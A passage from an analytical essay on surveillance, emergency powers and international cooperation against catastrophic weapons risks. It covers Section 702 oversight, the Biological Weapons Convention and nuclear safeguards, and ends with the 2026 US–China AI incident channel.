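| Monitoring of materials | Where a dangerous material is and who handles it | The site's operator and inspectors | An outside inspectorate |
| Duties on intermediaries | Customers' unusual purchases or payments | The company, then the police if it reports them | A regulator that can inspect and fine the company |
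| Provably beneficial surveillance | Signs of catastrophic danger; the details are open | Possibly several bodies with different motives | Outside overseers |
| Privacy-preserving computation | Only matches with a list of dangers | Whoever receives the matches | Auditors of the list and the software |

Institutions can limit surveillance of people by monitoring materials instead. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, compare a nuclear plant's records with the material on site, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. They learn almost nothing about people's private lives. Bostrom suggests tracking key biological materials and equipment in a similar way, along with monitoring scientists inside laboratories and protecting whistleblowers better.

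The second design relies on companies that already deal with the people concerned. In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Benjamin Wittes, who writes on national security law, and the law professor Gabriella Blum argue that new technologies let many private individuals threaten many others, and that the state can no longer protect people alone. They want the state to enlist the intermediaries between a technology and its users. Customer checks by DNA suppliers are one example. The government sees only the cases that companies report and doesn't hold a record of every customer.

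Banks have the longest experience with such duties. An industry group surveyed 19 American banks and found that their software raised about 16 million alerts in 2017, from which the banks filed some 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the typical bank, law enforcement followed up about 4 per cent of the reports. That figure probably understates the reports' value, because the industry wants lighter rules and the police may use a report without contacting the bank again. But banks do have an incentive to over-report, since a regulator may fine them for missing a criminal but seldom for reporting an innocent customer. A government could reduce over-reporting by grading the reports and telling companies which ones were useful. It should also give customers a way to appeal, because a company can refuse service without showing its evidence to a judge.

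Nielsen calls for a more ambitious approach, "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He proposes this as an alternative to proving that advanced AI is safe, because such a proof would not stop bad actors from building unsafe systems. He does not specify a design, and he is extremely hesitant about a regime like Bostrom's.

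Nielsen has two reasons for hope. The first is that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most of its citizens, yet companies like Apple seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. The second is that there are obvious improvements to try, since most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives, and have often faced no effective competition. The first reason is weaker, because Apple can't imprison anyone and operates under courts and a free press that a government with total surveillance might be able to silence.

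Privacy-preserving computation could supply part of such a design. It uses cryptography to let people compare information without showing it to one another. SecureDNA, a free system for screening DNA orders, already does this. Its software cuts an order into short fragments and disguises them. Several servers each apply part of a secret key, so none can carry out the comparison alone. The result shows whether a fragment matches a list of dangerous sequences, but the servers cannot read the order, and the customer cannot read the list, which could be misused if it were public.

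Apple planned a similar system in 2021 to find known images of child sexual abuse among photographs people uploaded from their phones. The company could not have seen anything until an account had about 30 matches, and then an employee would have reviewed them. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account in a year at less than one in a trillion. Security researchers objected that a government could force the company to add other images to the list, such as political cartoons, and users would never know. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

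Their objection applies to the whole approach. Cryptography can keep innocent people's data hidden, but people still have to decide what belongs on the list. Independent scientists could inspect a list of DNA sequences. A list of suspicious conversations or hand movements would be much harder to write, and a vague one would bring back the false alarms.

### The danger of lasting tyranny

The opposing fear is that a government with these powers could never be removed. The economist Bryan Caplan argued this in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book Bostrom co-edited on global catastrophic risks. Caplan observed that totalitarian governments have seldom lasted, partly because rulers die and their successors may not share their beliefs, and partly because people can see an alternative in richer, freer countries. He feared that technology could remove these weaknesses. Better surveillance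 would expose dissenters, including those inside the ruling party, before they could organise, and longer lives for rulers would delay succession.

Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a worldwide totalitarian government would arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, because rival countries would remain as examples and competitors. A worldwide system of tags would weaken that protection if one authority ran it.

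Bostrom accepts that surveillance could help despots survive rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. People who think everything they do is on record might also become more guarded and conventional. In a note, he adds that rulers today depend on their populations to work and to keep order. An AI police force and robot workers might end that dependence, which would remove one reason to keep people alive.

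Bostrom nevertheless sees a case for building the capacity early. A system like the Panopticon would take years to construct, while the warning before an attack might be hours or days. A state could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and acknowledges the risk that somebody will switch it fully on. He quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that operate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for years, but the cameras would still be there if a later government chose to ignore it.

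Bostrom replies that a careful surveillance system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in panic. But a panicking government could also take over the careful system and remove its limits. Which outcome is more likely depends on how hard the limits are to remove.

One way to weigh the two dangers is to compare how much each changes. A surveillance system is worth having only if

*yearly chance of catastrophe averted × harm of catastrophe > yearly chance of tyranny added × harm of tyranny*

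Suppose that universal surveillance cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, but adds a one in 10,000 chance of lasting tyranny. The averted risk is five times the added one, so the system is worth having only if the tyranny would be less than five times as bad as the catastrophe. Civilisation might recover within a few generations from losing 15 per cent of its people, so someone could easily judge a thousand years of Caplan's tyranny to be much more than five times worse. The answer changes if the catastrophe would kill everyone, although Caplan thought that even extinction might be preferable to an eternity of totalitarian rule.

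Suppose monitoring dangerous materials averts a tenth as much risk, one in 20,000 a year, but adds a one in 10 million chance of tyranny. The monitoring would be worth having unless tyranny were more than 500 times as bad as the catastrophe. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, but the comparison still gives institutions a reason to use narrow measures first, and to demand much stronger evidence of danger before watching people whom nobody suspects.

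Bostrom's argument supports only a capacity to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. It gives no reason to use the same cameras against tax evasion or protest. But surveillance powers tend to expand to other uses. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that Section 702 began as a temporary counterterrorism power and that agencies now use it against drug trafficking and for cybersecurity. A law could prevent such expansion by letting prosecutors use what the system finds only as evidence of a plot to cause mass deaths.

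### Warrants, auditors and divided control

To get a warrant, the police must show a judge their evidence against a particular person before they search. A warrant cannot authorise a system that watches everyone, because the judge would have no evidence about a particular person to examine, but requiring one can control what officials do with the data afterwards. Under Section 702, agencies also collect messages from Americans in contact with foreign targets, and the FBI can search these without a warrant. WSOC-TV reports that FBI analysts made improper searches related to the racial justice protests of 2020 and the Capitol riot of January 2021.

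Officials say a warrant requirement would be too cumbersome. When an attack is imminent, the law could let them search at once and justify the search to a judge afterwards. American law already allows this for some emergency wiretaps, with a seven-day deadline.

In 2024 Congress chose weaker rules that required sign-off, written reasons and records for searches of Americans' messages. In March 2026 the secret court that supervises the programme reportedly found that search filters had let analysts get round these rules. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that eight days after the ruling, the government said in a fact sheet that the FBI's compliance rate was 98.9 per cent. That figure would have left out the filtered look-ups if analysts did not log them as searches. The law required the government to publish the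 ruling or a summary by 13 September, but it had published neither by late October.

An independent auditor could catch such omissions, as the oversight board did with telephone records. But for most of the telephone programme's life, there was no working board to examine it. The 9/11 Commission recommended creating one in 2004, and Congress gave it its present form in 2007, but it did not have all five members until May 2013. Medine took office as chairman five days before newspapers began publishing the leaks that revealed the programme.

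In early 2025 President Trump fired the board's Democratic members. The board needs three members to conduct business, says Travis LeBlanc, one of those fired, in *Watching the Watchers*, an interview with Hendrix. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* explains that the firings left the board without a quorum, so the remaining member could publish her own report but not one from the board. A judge ruled the firings unlawful, but a federal appeals court suspended that ruling in July 2025 (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The case was still before the court in November 2026, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*.

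An auditor whom the president can dismiss provides little protection against the president. A legislature could suspend agencies' right to search the data whenever the audit board lacks a quorum. The government would then have a strong reason to keep the board working. The legislature would also have to stop its own members from blocking appointments just to end the surveillance, perhaps by letting judges fill vacancies temporarily.

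Dividing control of a surveillance system can prevent abuse. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates, and each official sees only what she needs. Suppose that five bodies decide independently whether to approve a search, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an improper search and a 95 per cent chance of approving a proper one. If all five must agree, only one improper search in 100,000 goes ahead, but so do only 77 per cent of proper ones. If any three are enough, 0.9 per cent of improper searches and 99.9 per cent of proper ones go ahead. These figures would not hold if a president could replace the members of three of the bodies, because their decisions would no longer be independent.

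### Powers that expire

Legislatures often put an expiry date on emergency powers, so that somebody has to justify keeping them. The telephone records programme shows how this can fail when the people who renew the powers work in secret and hear only the government's side. From late 2001 to early 2006, the NSA collected the records under presidential authorisations that the president renewed every 30 to 45 days. In May 2006 the secret court took over, with orders that it renewed about every 90 days. According to Medine, no judge wrote or published an opinion explaining why the bulk collection of telephone records was lawful until August 2013, after the leaks. Bulk collection ended in November 2015, after 14 years of short-term permissions.

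Section 702 reached its public expiry date in June 2026 without Congress renewing it. The House had rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, partly because Democrats objected to the president's choice of acting intelligence director. Collection continued because the law allows it until the court's yearly authorisation runs out. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* gives that date as 17 March 2027, and reports testimony by the director of national intelligence that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS.

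The deadline did give Congress time to argue about reforms without suddenly losing intelligence, which is an advantage if the danger is real. But an expiry date that leaves collection unchanged for nine months puts little pressure on the agencies. A law could instead narrow the power on the expiry date, for example by letting agencies keep watching existing targets but not add new ones.

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger rule in his 2004 article "The Emergency Constitution". The executive could act alone for a week or two after an attack. A simple majority of the legislature could then approve emergency powers for two months. The first two-month renewal would require a 60 per cent majority, the second 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. Ackerman also wanted opposition members to control the committees that oversee the powers, and the state to compensate innocent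 people it detained.

Ackerman's rule relies on fear fading. In October 2001 the House of Representatives passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, by 357 votes to 66 (84 per cent). In December 2005 it voted to renew the expiring parts by 251 to 174 (59 per cent). The first vote would have cleared every threshold in the rule, but the second would have missed even the lowest one above a simple majority.

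But Ackerman designed this system for temporary emergencies. An easy way to make a weapon of mass destruction would remain dangerous for as long as people knew it, and after six months a fifth of the legislature could end the main protection against it. Narrow controls on materials and suppliers are better placed in ordinary law, which stays in force without a special majority. Ackerman's rising majorities are more suitable for powers to watch people whom nobody suspects. Even there, a failed vote would end only the legal authority and leave the cameras and recordings in place. The law would also have to require officials to delete the data and remove the equipment, and let inspectors confirm that they had.

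## Getting states to act together

National laws on surveillance, research and materials apply only within a country's borders, but an epidemic that starts in one country can kill people everywhere. Everyone's safety therefore depends on the governments that are worst at preventing one.

### The weakest link

If each of the 193 UN member states independently has a 99 per cent chance of preventing every catastrophic attack from its territory over some period, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14 per cent. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each state could fail only about once in 1,800 such periods.

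These figures assume that every country contains people who could carry out such an attack. If only 30 countries do, the chance that all 30 prevent an attack is 74 per cent, but that chance falls as the technology spreads. States may also fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in screening software that many of them use. In the extreme case, where all 193 fail together or not at all, the chance that none fails is 99 per cent. A failure of all 193 would be much worse than a failure of one, though, because attacks could come from everywhere at once and no country would be able to help.

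Uneven capability lowers the chance that every state succeeds. Suppose 173 states each have a 99.9 per cent chance of success and the other 20 have only 90 per cent. The average is still almost 99 per cent, but the chance that all succeed drops to 10 per cent. Making the 173 strong states perfect would raise it only to 12 per cent, while bringing the 20 weak ones up to 99 per cent would raise it to 69 per cent. The advantage of strengthening weak states may be even larger in practice, since attackers who can travel will look for the country with the weakest controls.

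This makes mutual aid valuable. If other countries' police caught half of the attacks that each state missed in the original example, the chance of no attack would rise from 14 to 38 per cent. Richer countries also have good reason to pay for prevention in smaller ones, which have little incentive to spend enough themselves. A country with 0.1 per cent of the world's people would suffer about 8,000 of the deaths in an evenly spread pandemic that killed 8 million. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly guarded plant in Kazakhstan, with the Kazakh government's agreement, and compensated Kazakhstan for it. This probably improved American security more than spending the same money on guards at home would have.

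Bostrom draws the harsher conclusion that if one malicious use of a biological weapon could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack near-perfect means of preventing it. He compares a well-governed country that refused to watch its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. His argument allows for means other than surveillance, but they would have to be almost as reliable, and nobody has shown that any are.

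### An early attempt in Rome

European governments faced a milder version of this problem in the 1890s, when anarchists moved easily between countries. In September 1898 an Italian anarchist stabbed Empress Elisabeth of Austria to death in Geneva. Italy then invited the rest of Europe to a conference in Rome, where delegates from 21 countries met in secret for about a month.

The delegates agreed that anarchist violence was not a political crime, which mattered because many countries refused to extradite people for political crimes. Their final protocol called for laws against unauthorized possession of explosives, anarchist propaganda and membership of anarchist groups. It also proposed the death penalty for killing a head of state and a central office in each country to watch anarchists and share information with the other countries' offices.

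Few governments turned the protocol into law, and Britain did not sign it. The United States had not taken part in the conference, which Italy hosted. An anarchist who had been living in New Jersey later sailed to Europe and shot dead King Umberto of Italy in July 1900. After another anarchist killed President McKinley in 1901, Russia and Germany pressed for a firmer agreement. Ten governments signed a secret protocol in St Petersburg in 1904, but Britain and the United States did not join.

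The conference had more effect on police work. Forces began to describe suspects in a standard way and to deal with one another directly instead of going through diplomats. Nobody can say how many attacks this prevented, and the killings continued for years. But this cooperation shows that governments that disagree about what to outlaw can still help one another find a suspect.

### What states give up

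Later designs range from a telephone line to a world government. The table lists them from the least to the most demanding.

| Design | What states give up | How others check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Some secrecy about accidents | They mostly cannot |
| Duty to control non-state actors (Resolution 1540) | The freedom to leave dangerous materials unregulated | States report on themselves |
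| Treaty without verification (Biological Weapons Convention) | A class of weapons | Yearly declarations, and complaints to the Security Council |
| Inspection (nuclear safeguards) | The privacy of their nuclear plants | International inspectors |
| International ownership (Baruch Plan) | National control of an industry | An international body runs the plants and looks for secret ones |
| Mutual restraint (Deudney) | The freedom to use force alone | Members share control and watch one another |
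| Strong global governance (Bostrom) | The final say over their own security | A world body inspects and enforces |

### Incident channels and the US–China agreement

An incident channel lets one government quickly tell another that something has gone wrong, so that the other doesn't mistake an accident or a criminal's attack for an act of war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the 1967 war in the Middle East to explain what their fleets were doing.

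A crisis channel between governments is useless if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments have since agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

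They made that agreement, and one on AI, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, although officials had also met in Geneva in 2024. After the summit, both sides announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and continue the talks in November.

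The two announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's report, refers only to artificial intelligence, and China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

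The leaders' aims differed more. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

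Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the planned US-China AI incident channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The technology analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel.

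Triolo thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would likely prompt a call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the threshold to be higher, at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold could produce so many calls that officials stop taking them seriously, but a high one might delay the warning until the damage is done.

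International health rules offer a model for reporting AI incidents. A government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unexpected, it could spread abroad, or it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. The rule is clear, but governments that fear trade restrictions have still been slow to report. An AI reporting channel would have the same problem, because a government would be admitting that one of its leading companies had lost control of a system.

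Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

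The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. In the Chinese version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese version doesn't mention limits on military systems. The same article describes a narrower understanding from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

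The incident channel is better established than the military understanding because both governments have confirmed it in writing. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Trump has spoken of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), but VOA reports that he also opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

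Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He may be right, but an incident channel suits rivals better than most designs because each side benefits from a warning even if it trusts the other about nothing else. Danzig reasons similarly when he advises a country to help its opponents keep control of their own technology.

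### A duty to control non-state actors

Security Council Resolution 1540 addresses small actors most directly. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, soon after the world learned that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been running a private trade in nuclear technology. It binds all UN members, which may not help non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and must pass and enforce laws against anyone who tries. They must also account for and protect dangerous materials, and control their borders and exports.

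More than 180 of the 193 UN member states have reported to the Security Council's 1540 committee at least once, and many have passed new laws. The committee uses a long checklist to record what each state has done, and matches states that need help with others that offer it. Its reviews show steady progress but large gaps, particularly in securing biological materials. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate by ten years.

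This record shows that a resolution can get almost every state to write laws, but it gives much less evidence about whether states enforce them. The committee has only a small group of experts, cannot inspect without an invitation and cannot impose penalties itself. A government could pass every law on the checklist and never send an inspector to a laboratory. Visits by teams from other countries, which some states have already tried voluntarily, would give better evidence. They could start with the least capable states, where the arithmetic suggests help would do the most good.

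Some governments also objected to how the resolution was made. Treaties bind only the states that join them, but the Council's 15 members, five of them with permanent vetoes, wrote this resolution to bind every state. That avoided years of negotiation, but it may also have given governments that had no part in the drafting less reason to treat the duty as their own.

### A treaty without verification

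The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. Its nearly 190 members must also prevent anyone on their territory from doing so, which extends the ban to small groups through national law. The treaty has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but any permanent member can block an investigation there.

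The Soviet Union, one of the three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, and Russia did not admit it existed until 1992. Members have been supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and outbreaks since 1987, but in many years only about half have done so.

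Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Inspectors could well miss cheats, because a vaccine factory has much of the equipment a weapons programme needs, and staff can destroy a culture before an inspector arrives. Supporters reply that regular visits would still make cheating riskier and more expensive, even if they could never prove that a country was innocent.

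In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with a deadline at the end of 2025. By December 2024 the group was close to agreeing on two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to organise assistance, but it failed to reach the required consensus. The deadline passed without a verification system. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty using AI. AI might help to spot inconsistencies in declarations and trade records, but it could not make a state open its laboratories to inspectors.

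Verification would also be less effective against small groups than against states. Inspectors who visit declared laboratories would be unlikely to find a few people working in a rented room. For this purpose, modest reforms are more useful, such as common standards for securing dangerous pathogens and help for countries that cannot meet them.

### Inspection

Nuclear safeguards show what inspectors can do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency and open it to inspection. If enough of the most sensitive material for one bomb goes missing, the agency aims to detect the loss within about a month.

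In 1991 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at sites next to the ones they were visiting. Their task had been to check what Iraq declared, so they had not looked elsewhere. The agency then wrote a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought it into force. The agency was able to learn from its failure because the programme came to light before Iraq had a bomb.

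In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. Despite this evidence, other states could not agree on a response strong enough to stop the country's nuclear programme. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

Nuclear safeguards are meant to detect misuse by governments, and each state remains responsible for protecting its material from thieves. Safeguards help prevent theft only indirectly, because a plant that must account for every kilogram is more likely to notice when some is stolen. Applying the same method to pathogens would be much harder. Plutonium can be weighed, and the amount on site changes only when somebody moves or processes it. But a thief could take a few drops of a virus and grow more, leaving the original stock apparently complete.

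### International ownership

In 1946 the United States proposed going beyond inspection. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspectors could not control atomic energy if nations ran their own plants, because the work needed for power and for bombs was so similar. The committee proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage, starting with uranium mining. Any nation that ran such a plant itself would then be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no state could gain a monopoly by seizing those on its territory.

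Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added that violators should always be punished and that no state should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before any controls began, and insisted on keeping its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

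The order of the steps mattered because whichever side moved first would be exposed if the other did not follow through. Under Baruch's version, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. Under the Soviet version, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether Stalin was building his own, which he was. Smaller steps taken in turn might have reduced this risk, but Stalin probably would not have accepted foreign control on any terms.

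Collingridge's dilemma also applies to ownership. By 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union both had atomic bombs, and each had an industry and an army with an interest in keeping them. An international authority for a new and dangerous kind of laboratory would have fewer established owners to displace, but it would have to persuade governments to give up something before they knew its value.

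### Restraint without a ruler

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people need protection both from anarchy, in which nobody restrains anyone, and from hierarchy, in which nobody restrains the ruler. Republics provide this protection at home by dividing power so that each part can check the others. Deudney wants states to check one another in a similar way, as a middle course between remaining rivals and forming a world government.

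Deudney thinks the area that needs a common government depends on how much violence people can do to one another, and how fast. When an army took weeks to cross a province, neighbouring kingdoms could survive without shared institutions. Nuclear missiles can cross the world in half an hour, so he thinks states can no longer provide security alone. His main historical model is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War, when the states kept their own militias but bound themselves not to fight one another. Applying this model to nuclear weapons would mean arms control so deep that no government could launch an attack quickly or by itself.

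The early American union is an encouraging model because sovereign states created it, but it ended in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. The states also had similar institutions and a common language. China and Russia are not republics in Deudney's sense, and a union without them would leave some of the most capable states unrestrained. Mutual restraint among states also does not by itself stop small groups, so members would have to help one another police them, as the governments in Rome tried to do.

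### For and against a central authority

The strong global governance Bostrom describes would cover every state. In his "safe first strike" scenario, a world body could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons, inspect them as intrusively as necessary, and perhaps keep its own arsenal in case any state rearmed. If a biological weapon became easy to make, the body could compel reluctant governments to police their territory. Bostrom thinks that global governance, combined with preventive policing, would protect against most civilisational vulnerabilities, and that it might also prevent ordinary wars and reduce military spending. He says little about how rival powers would come to accept it, and does not judge whether it would be worth the dangers.

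He names several of the dangers of a world government. It would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, political progress might end, because the rulers could forbid the experiments that would show people a better way. It would also be further from the people it governed than any national government is, and might become slow and self-serving.

If a single world authority replaced national regulators, the loss of experimentation would affect safety too. China and the European Union grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator, the FAA, did. If the FAA had been the world's only aviation regulator, the aircraft might have flown for longer. Whoever designs a world authority is also likely to be powerful already. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons but bars its other members from having them, and the same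 five hold vetoes in the Security Council.

One argument for acting together is that local authorities cannot stop a harm that crosses every border, even if most of them are good. A country can choose its own tax system and live with the results, but it has no such choice about a pandemic that began elsewhere. Countries would also have little chance to learn from another country's experiment with lax laboratory rules if its failure killed their own people.

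Both arguments are sound, because they concern different dangers. Suppose each of 193 states independently has a 10 per cent chance of falling under tyranny this century. Some will almost certainly stay free, which is the protection Caplan saw in having many countries. A world government with the same 10 per cent chance would remove that protection. But having many independent governments also makes a catastrophic attack more likely, for the same reason that having many independent laboratories does.

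A central authority would not automatically prevent attacks. It would still need police and inspectors in all 193 countries, and if each country's office had a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all succeeded would be 14 per cent. A central authority would be safer only if it raised standards in the weakest places, and states can sometimes do that without one. The campaign against smallpox had to succeed in every country, although the World Health Organization could not force any of them to take part. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, the United States gave money and experts, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

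Eradicating smallpox was easier than stopping a hidden attacker would be. Every government wanted to be rid of the disease, patients had visible symptoms, and the virus could not deliberately evade vaccinators. The eradication campaign is better evidence that states can cooperate on tasks they already want done, such as securing laboratories, than that they can cooperate against a weapon anyone could make at home.

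For the first kind of task, states could create an authority with a single narrow power, such as inspecting every laboratory that holds the most dangerous pathogens. Anyone who took over that authority could close laboratories or steal secrets, but could not use it to govern the world. An authority meant to prevent people from making a weapon out of common materials would need power over nearly everyone's daily life, and a takeover of it would be as dangerous as Bostrom's critics fear.
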